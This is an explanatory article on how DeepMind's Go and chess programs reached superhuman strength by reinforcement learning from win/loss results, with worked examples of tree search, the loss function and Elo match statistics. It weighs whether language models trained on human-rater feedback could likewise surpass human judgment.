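# Superhuman game play from win/loss signals, and whether language models can outgrow human judgment the same way

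## Games, rewards and human raters

AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero are game-playing programs that the London laboratory DeepMind built in the second half of the 2010s. All three play the board game Go better than any person. DeepMind trained them with *reinforcement learning*, in which a system acts and receives a score, and the training procedure then changes the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For these programs, the score depended on who won the game. The first AlphaGo also learned from records of human games, but AlphaZero started from random moves and used no human knowledge except the rules.

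Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also go through reinforcement learning, but their score has often come from people who read the answers and say which they prefer. Some researchers think this reliance on human judgment limits how far language models can go. One of them is David Silver, who worked on all three game programs and has long argued that only reinforcement learning can take AI past human knowledge. Silver's departure from Google DeepMind to found a company pursuing "superintelligence" became public in January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI startup*).

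### Learning noughts and crosses from results

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show the whole method. Suppose a program knows the rules but nothing about good play. It receives a *reward*, the number that training tries to raise, only when a game ends: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A reward that depends only on the final result, and not on anyone's opinion of the moves, is called a *win signal*.

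A single number at the end of a game gives little information about which moves were good, so the program also keeps a table with a *value estimate* for every position. This estimate predicts how the game will end from that position, and it starts at 0. After each game, the program takes each position it passed through and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the estimate for the next position, or towards the final result if the game ended there, with a win counting as 1. If A and B are the last two positions before a win, the first win through them raises B from 0 to 0.1 but leaves A at 0, because B was still 0 when A was updated. The second raises A to 0.01 and B to 0.19. Over thousands of games, credit for winning spreads back from the end of the game to the early moves that prepared the win, without a teacher having to identify those moves.

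The program's *policy* assigns a probability to each possible action. On the empty board, an untrained policy gives each of the nine squares a probability of one in nine. As the value estimates improve, the policy shifts towards moves that lead to high-valued positions. The program still has to try other moves sometimes, since it learns nothing about a move it never plays.

*Tree search* means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. Here it is noughts' turn:

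```
 X |   |
---+---+---
   | O |
---+---+---
   |   | X
```

Two corners and four edge squares are free. Noughts can hold the draw by taking any edge square. Taking a corner looks attractive because it makes two noughts in a row and threatens a third, but it loses. Crosses has to block in the last corner, and the block creates two threats, of which noughts can stop only one. A search four moves deep finds this.

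In *self-play*, the program generates its training games by playing against itself or an earlier version of itself, so its opponent gets stronger as it improves. Against an opponent that moved at random, it would learn a few crude traps and then improve little, because those traps would keep winning.

A table is enough for noughts and crosses, which has fewer than 20,000 ways to fill the board, but chess and Go have far too many positions for one. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero uses a neural network instead. The network takes in a position, including one it has never encountered, and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the position's value. As in the small example, the win signal comes from the rules, which score the final position −1, 0 or +1.

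### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 points where the lines of a 19-by-19 grid cross. Black goes first, and stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines, not diagonally, form a *group*. An empty point next to any stone in the group is a *liberty* of the whole group. When a player fills an enemy group's last liberty, they *capture* the group and remove it from the board. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, so it takes four enemy stones to capture it. To prevent endless recapturing, no move may recreate an earlier position of the whole board. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then counts its stones on the board plus the empty points that only its own stones surround, and the higher count wins. White normally gets a few extra points for moving second.

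Human Go players rarely play on until every point is settled. They stop when they agree on who controls what and which stones are as good as dead. In the interview *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, the roboticist Eric Jang explains that Go programs instead train under a version of the rules named after John Tromp and Bill Taylor, because a computer can apply it to any final position without judgment. If Black has not captured White's hopeless stones inside Black's territory, the count treats them as alive and may credit White with points around them that any human player would call lost. The program therefore has to play the game out, perhaps for 300 moves, before it finds out who won. Jang estimates that a naive count gives around 361 to the power of 300 possible continuations. No search can cover that many, so a Go program depends heavily on its policy and value estimates to decide where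 to look.

### Learning from raters

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This makes it fluent, but a fluent response to a question need not be helpful, and there is no obvious formula for helpfulness. Most adults can pick the better of two explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old, but few could write down a rule for choosing. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, says the method exists because people can judge many things that they cannot specify.

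*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, turns such judgments into a reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the recipe that was standard for several years. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. After the model is first trained to imitate answers written by people, the recipe has three steps.

1. Raters compare answers. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who ranked alternative answers from the model to the same prompt. The training set for this step covered about 33,000 prompts.
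2. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict the raters' choices. It gives every answer a number, r, and training adjusts those numbers until they fit the comparisons. In the usual formula, which Lambert sets out, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal numbers mean an even chance. A lead of 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 about 88%.
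3. The language model trains against the reward model. It answered some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. People supplied no labels for this step. A penalty usually discourages the model from drifting far from where it started.

The language model is the policy, a whole answer counts as one action, and the reward model takes the place of the rules in noughts and crosses.

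Raters preferred OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons, and they also preferred a version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. Contractors who had supplied no training data had much the same preferences. These results are mostly evidence that the model learned to write what people like these contractors prefer. Ouyang and colleagues similarly describe their work as fitting the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mainly their contractors and researchers.

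Errors can enter an RLHF reward when raters misjudge an answer or when the reward model mispredicts the raters' judgments. A *verifiable reward* avoids both problems by using a program to compare a final answer with an answer key, run code against a suite of tests, or pass a formal proof to a proof checker. Lambert calls the RLHF reward a "proxy" and the verifiable one "exact", but the check is exact only about what it covers. An answer key doesn't check the reasoning behind the final answer, and a test suite checks only the cases that somebody thought to include. Lambert also describes a shift in recent years towards verifiable rewards in language model training, with human preferences still in use but no longer the main focus.

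### The argument from games

The case for taking games as the model runs as follows.

1. Training on a judge's approval teaches the judge's errors along with the judge's knowledge.
2. A win signal does not depend on anyone's opinion of the moves.
3. Systems trained on a win signal passed the best human players.
4. So language models given a comparable signal can pass their human raters.

The board above illustrates the claim about judges. Suppose raters have learned that corners are worth more than edges. This is a good rule of thumb because a corner lies on three possible winning lines and an edge square on two, but in that position the raters would approve of the corner move, which loses. An *approval-trained player*, a hypothetical program rewarded for moves that human judges like instead of for winning, would learn both the rule and the raters' mistake in this position. Further training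 on the same approval would reinforce the mistake.

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that relying on an expert to judge an agent's actions usually leads to "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the system cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. Kahn applies this point to AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, in which the program played a move that commentators took for a blunder. Kahn suggests that the kind of raters who train chatbots might have given the move a thumbs-down. The Decoder reported that the researcher Andrej Karpathy has drawn the same contrast between AlphaGo and RLHF.

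A win signal in Go doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of particular moves, but it does depend on human opinion about the goal, because people invented the game and decided what counts as winning. Silver and Sutton make the same distinction when they recommend "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. These can include reports from people. Someone who eats a cake and says whether it was tasty provides a grounded reward for the recipe, while an expert who reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will be tasty does not. On this account, the problem is judging an action before its effects are known, not human feedback itself.

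Game-playing programs have already surpassed the best human players. AlphaGo beat Lee. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero, within a day of starting from random play, had overtaken the leading programs in chess and shogi (Japanese chess), which were already stronger than any human. It lost none of its 100 match games against the chess program Stockfish.

The remaining step, from games to language models, depends mostly on the word "comparable", which leaves at least five conditions unstated. A win at Go meets all of them, and anyone making the argument needs to say how far a language model's reward must meet them too.

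Go has *closed rules*, which fix every action a player can take, so nothing else can affect the result. A Go program can only place a stone or pass. It cannot edit the score, distract the opponent or change the program that counts the points.

Go also allows *fast and exact simulation*. A computer can work out exactly which position follows from any move with very little computation, and a simulated game is equivalent to a real one in every way that matters. AlphaZero relied on this in its training, which ran for 700,000 rounds of adjustment, each on a batch of 4,096 positions, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips used only to generate games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2018)*, a survey of the field, attributes the supply of self-play games to a perfect model or precise rules, and lists this dependence as a limitation of the AlphaGo family.

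Training on wins and losses requires an opponent of similar strength, because a player that wins or loses every game gets the same score whatever it does and has nothing to learn from. In a two-player game, self-play provides such an opponent automatically by having the model play a copy of itself. Answering a question or writing a report involves no opponent for a copy to play, so something else would have to keep the difficulty matched to the model's ability as it improves.

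Games also have *a result that settles success*. In Go, the final count determines who won, and winning is what the players wanted. Passing tests may be good evidence that a computer program works, and better blood readings may be good evidence that a treatment helped the patient, but neither result is the success itself.

The last condition is *agreement on what success is*. All Go players accept the same definition of winning. This is different from having a conclusive result, because people can measure something accurately and still disagree about whether it was the right goal. Two editors may agree that one summary is shorter and the other more complete, yet prefer different ones. Ouyang and colleagues encountered this problem with InstructGPT, and say more study is needed of how such models perform where people disagree about the desired behaviour.

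Outside games, a task can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A school arithmetic test has a settled result and an agreed standard but no opponent. A formal debate has an opponent, often a well-matched one, but its result is a panel's opinion. Premise 4 therefore needs a separate argument for each condition, showing either that training a language model on the task meets the condition or that the model can surpass its raters without it.

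## How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn from wins alone

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the first AlphaGo learned by imitating human players before it learned from wins. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, dropped the human games and kept most of the other parts in a simpler form.

### The 2016 AlphaGo

The team first trained a network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from games between strong players on KGS, an online Go server. Training on examples that come with the right answer is called *supervised learning*. The network's first choice matched the human move in 57% of the positions that the team had kept out of training.

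A copy of this network then improved through self-play. It played randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, because a network that plays only its latest version may learn to beat that version and little else. After each batch of games, training made the moves from won games slightly more likely and the moves from lost games slightly less likely. This assigns credit crudely, since a terrible move in a won game is reinforced as much as the move that won it. The method works only because bad moves are more common in lost games, and that difference takes many games to show. AlphaGo played about 1.3 million games in this stage.

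The copy trained by self-play beat the original human-trained network in more than 80% of their games. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations for each move. Silver and colleagues compare this with the 11% that the best previous network trained only on human moves had scored against Pachi. Self-play explains only part of that jump, because the earlier network was weaker than AlphaGo's own human-trained network, which won 55% of its games against Pachi in a separate tournament where Pachi ran four times as many simulations per move.

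In the third stage, the team trained a second network to estimate the value of positions. They first trained it on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised who had won each game, and its error on new positions was about twice its error on the training set. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on a single position from each, which nearly closed the gap between the two errors.

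During a match, AlphaGo's tree search used the policy to pick out promising moves. It judged the resulting positions by averaging the value estimate with the result of a *rollout*, a fast, rough simulation of the rest of the game. The search worked better with the human-trained policy than with the self-play policy, even though the self-play policy was stronger. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best. So human games shaped which moves the finished program considered, and the win signal mostly shaped how it judged the resulting positions.

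### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, replaced the separate policy and value networks with one network and dropped the rollouts. The input is the arrangement of stones in the current position and the seven before it, plus the colour to play. The network has two outputs:

- p, a probability for each of 362 moves (the 361 points and a pass)
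- v, a value estimate between −1 and 1 for the player about to move

The network's behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. These start at random values, so the network plays its first games at random. Training then runs in a loop.

1. The program plays against itself. Before every move it runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, guided by the current network, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
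2. For each position, the program stores how the search divided its simulations among the possible moves. When the game ends, it adds the result.
3. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to the search's division and v moves closer to the result.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

### Choosing where to look

A simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play through the tree of continuations that earlier simulations have built. At each position s on the way, it has to choose a move a. The program takes the move with the highest value of

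Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where U(s,a) = c_puct · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

The symbols have these meanings:

- N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have already chosen move a in position s.
- Σ_b N(s,b) is the total of those counts over all moves b available in s.
- Q(s,a) is the average evaluation of the positions that those simulations reached after a.
- P(s,a) is the probability that the network gave to a before any search.
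- c_puct is a constant that sets how much weight U gets against Q.

Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. U is a bonus for moves that the network rates as likely, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often.

Suppose this position has three legal moves, c_puct is 1, and the search has run 36 simulations from it. All the numbers here are invented.

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
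| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 29 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The square root of 36 is 6, so B's bonus is 1 × 0.3 × 6 / (1 + 5) = 0.30. The next simulation goes to B, even though A has both the higher probability and the better average, because A has already had 29 visits and B only 5.

The simulation continues from B in the same way until it reaches a position that is new to the tree, which the network evaluates once. The program then includes the evaluation in the average Q of every move on the path, reversing the sign at alternate moves because a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other. If the evaluation is 0.70 from the viewpoint of the player choosing between A, B and C, B's average rises from 0.10 to 0.20 and the next simulation goes to B again. If it is −0.50, B's average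 falls to 0 and its total to about 0.26, so the next simulation goes to A. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the program scores the final position by the rules instead of using the network's estimate.

After 1,600 simulations, the visit counts might be 400 for A, 1,120 for B and 80 for C. The paper calls their shares of the total, here 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, the search probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks its move at random in these proportions, which keeps the games varied. After that it plays the most-visited move. It also mixes random noise into P at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search may still visit a move the network rates very low.

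### The loss function

Training needs a single number for how wrong the network was about a position. This is the *loss*, l, and training changes the parameters in small steps that reduce it:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

In the first term, z is the result of the game for the player whose turn it was, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If v was 0.2 and that player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64.

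The second term, −πᵀ log p, compares the network's probabilities, p, with the search's, π. To calculate it, multiply each move's π by the logarithm of its p, add up the products, and reverse the sign. The term is smallest when p equals π. In the example, the network gave the three moves 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search gave them 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. With natural logarithms, the term is 1.09, and it would fall to 0.75 if the network matched the search exactly.

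In the last term, θ stands for all the network's parameters and ‖θ‖² for the sum of their squares. The constant c is 0.0001 and is unrelated to c_puct. The term keeps the parameters small, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training data.

Each training step uses 2,048 positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. The result z comes from the rules of Go and π comes from the program's own search, so the formula contains no human moves or human opinions of moves.

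### Why the search improves on the network that guides it

A network can improve by copying a search that relies on the same network, because the network evaluates a position without looking ahead, while the search applies the network to hundreds of later positions and combines the results. Later positions are usually easier to evaluate, since threats have been carried out or stopped by then. The search also tries the opponent's replies, which lowers the average evaluation of a move that looks strong but has a simple refutation. Silver and colleagues point out in their first paper on AlphaZero that the network's mistakes on individual positions partly cancel out when the search averages over many positions.

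For example, suppose the network gives a high probability to the two free corners in the noughts-and-crosses position from the previous section, where a corner loses and an edge draws. The first simulations go to the corners and soon reach lost positions, so the corners' averages drop and the remaining simulations go to the edges. Most of the visits end up on edges, so training raises the network's probability for edges in this position and others like it. The next search starts from this better guess and can use its simulations to make finer distinctions.

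Search still adds a lot of strength after training has finished. AlphaGo Zero's final network, playing its most likely move without search, was rated slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. With search, the same network was stronger than every earlier version.

This process isn't guaranteed to improve the network. At the start, the value estimates are noise, so the search offers little useful guidance except where it reaches the end of a game. To guard against bad updates, the team tested the network after every 1,000 training steps. The new version played 400 games against the best version so far, and replaced it in generating training games only if it won more than 55% of them. Silver and colleagues report that learning went smoothly, without the oscillations and sudden forgetting that earlier research had led people to expect. They found this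 experimentally in Go and don't prove that the loop must keep improving.

### From one result to single moves

A 200-move game produces one result but gives AlphaGo Zero 200 training examples. Each pairs a position with the final result from the viewpoint of the player to move. Even the opening position gets the final result as its target straight away, whereas in noughts and crosses, credit moved back from the end of the game one position at a time.

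Many of these targets are misleading. A player may blunder on move 50 and win anyway because the opponent blunders on move 90, and the position after the first blunder then goes into the training data as a win. The squared error in the loss function deals with this because it is minimised by predicting the average result for each kind of position. If players win 30% of games after the blunder and 60% after a sound alternative, the best estimates are 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The same middle-game position never recurs thousands of times, so the network has to learn these averages by generalising across similar positions.

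The search then compares the two estimates and runs most of its simulations on the sound move. The visit counts become the policy's training target at move 50, so the final result becomes feedback on a particular move. This is a big improvement on the 2016 self-play stage, which reinforced every move in a won game equally.

To save computing time, the program resigned training games when its own value estimates fell below a threshold. The recorded results of those games depended on its judgment as well as on the rules, so a biased estimate could have reinforced itself. As a check, the program played 10% of games to the end and used them to keep the share of resigned games it could have won below 5%.

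### How much play it took

The first run of AlphaGo Zero lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. The second run used a network with twice as many blocks of layers, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games.

Silver and colleagues report that three hours into the shorter run, AlphaGo Zero went greedily for captures, as human beginners do. By 19 hours its play showed the basics of influence, territory and keeping groups alive, and by 70 hours it was fighting several complicated battles at once. It learned skills in a different order from people. The *ladder*, a zigzag chase that can run right across the board, is among the first things a human player learns, but AlphaGo Zero learned it only much later in training.

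### Human games compared with self-play

The same paper includes the most direct test of what human examples contribute. The team trained a second network of the same design for three days to predict the moves in the KGS games, gave it the same kind of search, and compared it with the AlphaGo Zero network from the three-day run.

The human-trained network's first choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions from a separate collection of professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. The human-trained network also played better at first, since the self-play network began with random moves. But the self-play network overtook it within the first 24 hours of training and finished much stronger, even though it was worse at predicting professionals' moves.

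The self-play network also predicted the winners of the professional games better, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207 for the network trained on human games. (These figures come from the paper's table of results, but its main text states the reverse.) This comparison is uneven, because the team gave the game result only a hundredth of its usual weight when training on human games, to stop the network memorising who had won.

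The playing result is strong evidence that self-play was a better route to strength than imitating these human games, but weaker evidence about why. The human games came from amateurs and numbered at most in the hundreds of thousands, while self-play supplied millions of games by an improving player. The two networks' data therefore differed in amount and standard of play as well as in source. The experiment also did not include a player trained on human approval. The human-trained network learned to copy the moves people made, which is different from learning to make moves people would approve of.

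The paper also describes AlphaGo Master, which used the same training method and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept some hand-designed inputs. Master beat top professionals online, so starting from human games does not by itself limit a player to human level if later training rewards winning. AlphaGo Zero's victory over Master shows that the human games weren't necessary, but not that they did harm, because the two programs also differed in other ways.

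### From Go to chess and shogi

AlphaGo Zero still relied on two features of Go. A Go position means the same thing after a rotation or reflection, so the team could turn each position into eight training examples. Go also has no draws under the scoring the program used. Chess has draws, and rotating a chess position changes its meaning because pawns move only forwards.

In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues made the method more general, mostly by removing parts of it. AlphaZero doesn't use board rotations or reflections, even in Go. It estimates the average result, including draws, whereas AlphaGo Zero estimated the chance of winning. It also drops the 400-game test for new versions. Instead, it continually updates a single network and always uses the latest version to play the next training games. The loss function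 is the same.

The team also kept almost all the settings the same across the three games, changing only the amount of random noise in the search and the schedule for the size of the training steps. They even kept a network design that suits Go better than chess. The network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, which fits Go because the game is about adjacent stones, but fits chess less well because a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

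AlphaZero trained for about 9 hours on chess, 12 hours on shogi and 13 days on Go. The team's earlier paper reports the same training times for chess and shogi, with 44 million training games for chess and 24 million for shogi. Each search in training used 800 simulations, half as many as in AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues report that every independent run reached similar strength, so the outcome doesn't seem to have depended on a lucky start.

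At the time, the chess program Stockfish judged positions with a formula that strong players and programmers had designed and tuned by hand. The formula included the value of each piece, the safety of the king and the structure of the pawns. AlphaZero had no such formula and no library of openings or solved endgames. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and its network steered the search towards the few lines of play that looked most promising.

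AlphaZero still relied on some information specific to each game. It had the complete rules, which it used to find legal moves, work out the position after each move in a search and score finished games. The team also designed the format in which the network receives positions and returns moves. For chess, the input includes whether castling is still legal. It also includes how often the position has occurred and how many moves have passed without a capture or pawn move, since the draw rules depend on both counts. The output covers 4,672 possible moves in chess and 11,259 in shogi, and the program sets the probability of any illegal move to zero. Silver and colleagues tried a simpler list of moves for both games and got almost identical results with slightly slower training, so the details of the format probably mattered little.

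The designers also scaled the search noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game, and counted chess and shogi games that exceeded a maximum length as draws. They trained a separate network for each game from random parameters, so chess training reused the procedure from Go but nothing the Go network had learned.

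## Proving superhuman strength by match results

A game program is *superhuman* if it beats the best human players, not just a good professional, under normal match conditions. It doesn't have to play perfectly.

A referee can certify a match result without understanding why the moves were good or bad. The referee checks that every move is legal, that both sides keep to their time and that neither gets outside help, and then applies the scoring rule. Someone who learned Go last week could do this for a game between two programs far stronger than any professional. The score stands even if an expert thinks the winner played badly.

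### Elo ratings

An *Elo rating*, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, is a strength number calculated from results. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the score when they meet:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings of players A and B. E_A is A's expected score per game, with a win counting as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If A is 400 points ahead, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. In Go, where draws are rare, this means roughly 91 wins in 100 games. In chess it could also mean 82 wins and 18 draws. The expected score is about 0.76 for a 200-point lead and 0.5 for equal ratings.

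After a game, a simple version of the Elo system adds K × (actual score − expected score) to each player's rating, where K is a constant. With K at 20, a player rated 400 points above the opponent gains about 2 points for a win and drops about 18 for a loss. Only gaps between ratings matter, so ratings from two groups of players can't be compared if the groups never play each other.

The formula also gives an estimated rating lead from a match result. If a player scores a share s of the points, the estimated lead is 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)). A 4–1 win is a share of 0.8, which gives a lead of 241 points. A 60–0 win gives no finite estimate, because the formula divides by zero. The lead must be large, but we can't tell how large from the result alone.

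### Allowing for luck

The weaker player sometimes wins a short match. Suppose two players are equally strong and never draw, so that each game is like a coin toss. Five games can go 32 equally likely ways, and a given player wins at least four games in 6 of them, so the chance of doing at least as well as 4–1 is 19%. That player's chance of winning 60 games in a row is about one in a billion billion.

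A 4–1 result doesn't rule out that the winner is the weaker player, because a player with only a 34% chance of winning each game would still do at least that well about one time in twenty. To win 60–0 equally often, a player would need about a 95% chance in each game, which corresponds to a lead of more than 500 Elo points. These figures assume that the chance is the same in every game and that one result doesn't affect the next.

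### AlphaGo's results

The last column of this table gives the chance that the program would do at least this well against opponents of its own strength.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Wins–losses | Chance if equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui | 5–0 | 1 in 32 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | 4–1 | 6 in 32 |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Professionals online | 60–0 | about 1 in 10¹⁸ |
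| May 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie | 3–0 | 1 in 8 |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero (three-day run) | The AlphaGo that beat Lee | 100–0 | about 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero (40-day run) | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 | under 1 in 10¹⁵ |

Fan was the European champion but ranked well below the world's best, so the first match showed only professional strength. Fan also won two of five faster, informal games. Lee was one of the strongest players in history, but the 4–1 score is weak statistical evidence by itself.

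The online games provide much stronger evidence. An unknown account, called Master on one server and Magister on another, beat many leading professionals before Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, revealed that it was AlphaGo. The European Go Federation's *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo* counts 60 straight wins, including victories over Ke Jie and Park Junghwan, the top players in China and Korea, although Scientific American mentioned a possible exception in one game. All the games were fast, which favours a computer because people make more mistakes when they hurry. The match with Ke, then ranked first in the world, allowed much more thinking time. Only the first game was close on the scoreboard, and AlphaGo won it by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Three games are weak statistical evidence, but together with the online run they make speed an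 unlikely explanation for the wins.

In *AlphaGo's next move* (2017), Hassabis and Silver announced that the event with Ke would be AlphaGo's last. AlphaGo Zero appeared five months later, and DeepMind never published a match between it and a person. The case for calling it superhuman therefore rests on its wins against programs that had beaten top players. DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee. It later beat Master, which had beaten nearly all the top players.

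### The dispute over Stockfish

The evidence that AlphaZero is superhuman at chess is also indirect. Chess programs had been stronger than the best people for years, so DeepMind tested AlphaZero against Stockfish, the winner of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. In the 2017 match, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, for a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points.

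The version of AlphaZero that played the match had trained for about nine hours. The four-hour figure often reported in the news came from test games at one second per move, which Silver and colleagues used to track its progress.

Many chess players and programmers objected to the conditions. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, collected reactions from grandmasters and from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. Romstad made several complaints:

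- Each side had exactly one minute per move. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into helping it spend extra time at critical moments, and the fixed limit made this useless.
- Stockfish had only 1 gigabyte of memory for positions it had already analysed, which was far too little for the 64 threads it was running.
- The version was a year old.

Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected to the hardware, comparing Stockfish's machine to a laptop and AlphaZero's to a supercomputer. He was confusing the hardware used for training with the hardware used for play. AlphaZero had trained on thousands of Google's specialised chips, but it used four in the match. Others pointed out that Stockfish had no library of prepared opening moves, which chess programs normally use in competition.

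AlphaZero played Stockfish in a longer match in early 2018, and DeepMind published the results that December. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that it won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in its championship. Pete (2018) reports in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* that Stockfish also had 32 gigabytes of memory and a database of solved endgames. AlphaZero won further matches against a newer development version of Stockfish and against a Stockfish with a strong opening library, though the library helped Stockfish, which won a substantial number of games as White.

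The two kinds of hardware are hard to compare directly, so DeepMind also varied the thinking time. Pete reports that AlphaZero stayed ahead with a tenth of Stockfish's time and fell behind at a thirtieth. This addresses much of the hardware objection, but it can't show how well Stockfish would have played if its developers had designed it for AlphaZero's chips.

The critics' doubts about the size of the win were reasonable. AlphaZero's score fell from 64% in the first match to 57.5% in the second, roughly halving its estimated lead from 100 Elo points to 52. Draws rose from 72% to 84%, as Romstad had expected. Both programs had also changed between the matches, so the new conditions may not explain the whole difference. But AlphaZero still won 155 of the 161 games that had a winner in the second match, too many to plausibly attribute to luck.

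DeepMind ran both matches and never released AlphaZero, so outsiders couldn't repeat them. Volunteers instead rebuilt the method from the published description in an open-source program called Leela Chess Zero. In 2020 it beat Stockfish 52½–47½ in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship. Stockfish then added a neural network of its own and has won the main computer events since. The 2018 result is still valid for the versions that played, but it doesn't show which of their successors is stronger.

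### What a match leaves open

A match tests a player only in the positions that come up. In Silver and colleagues' first AlphaZero paper, AlphaZero lost no games in its main 2017 match against Stockfish. In another 1,200 games against Stockfish, which started from twelve popular human openings, it won 290 and lost 24. A match also tests a player only against the opponents who take part, and weak programs built to find a particular flaw have since beaten very strong Go programs.

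Strength doesn't have to be *transitive* either. A can usually beat B, and B can usually beat C, without A usually beating C. Suppose A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%, as in a noisy version of rock-paper-scissors. If they all play each other equally often, they finish with the same Elo rating, and the formula predicts 50% for every pairing. All three predictions are wrong, and more games won't correct them, because one number per player can't represent a cycle.

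Comparing two players indirectly, through other opponents, assumes there is no cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Silver and colleagues gave the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol a rating of 3,739 and the fully trained AlphaGo Zero 5,185. Taken literally, the gap of 1,446 points means that AlphaGo Zero would lose about one game in 4,100. A hundred games are too few to measure such a small chance, so the estimate depends on adding up smaller gaps between players of intermediate strength.

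Adding up Elo rating gaps is riskiest when all the players come from the same self-play run. If each new version beats the previous one 76% of the time, ten new versions add about 2,000 Elo points. Some of that gain may come from learning the previous version's habits, which doesn't help against other opponents. The remedy is to include outside opponents, as DeepMind did with Stockfish. This is harder once a program is far ahead of every available outsider, because winning every game shows that the gap is large but doesn't measure it.

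These are good reasons to distrust the exact ratings, but they don't seriously weaken the main claim about AlphaGo. Master beat dozens of professionals with different styles, and AlphaGo Zero beat Master by a wide margin. It would be strange if the same professionals, playing normally, could beat AlphaGo Zero. These matches didn't test whether someone who set out to find a weakness could beat it.

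### From wins to votes

Researchers can also test language models on games. *Slay the Spire* is a single-player card game in which the player either survives a series of fights or dies. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its attempts at the easiest setting but 17% at the hardest, where the top human players win an estimated 85%. These win rates suggest, without anyone having to judge the model's moves, that it plays well below the best humans there.

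Most uses of language models don't produce a win or a loss. The best-known public ranking of chatbots, launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, uses votes instead. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie. The site then fits ratings to the votes using a formula of the same form as Elo's.

The reward model in RLHF also uses this formula, but in different units. A lead of 1 in reward equals a lead of about 174 Elo points. A leaderboard of this kind estimates scores from the public's votes, just as a reward model learns to score from the choices of hired raters.

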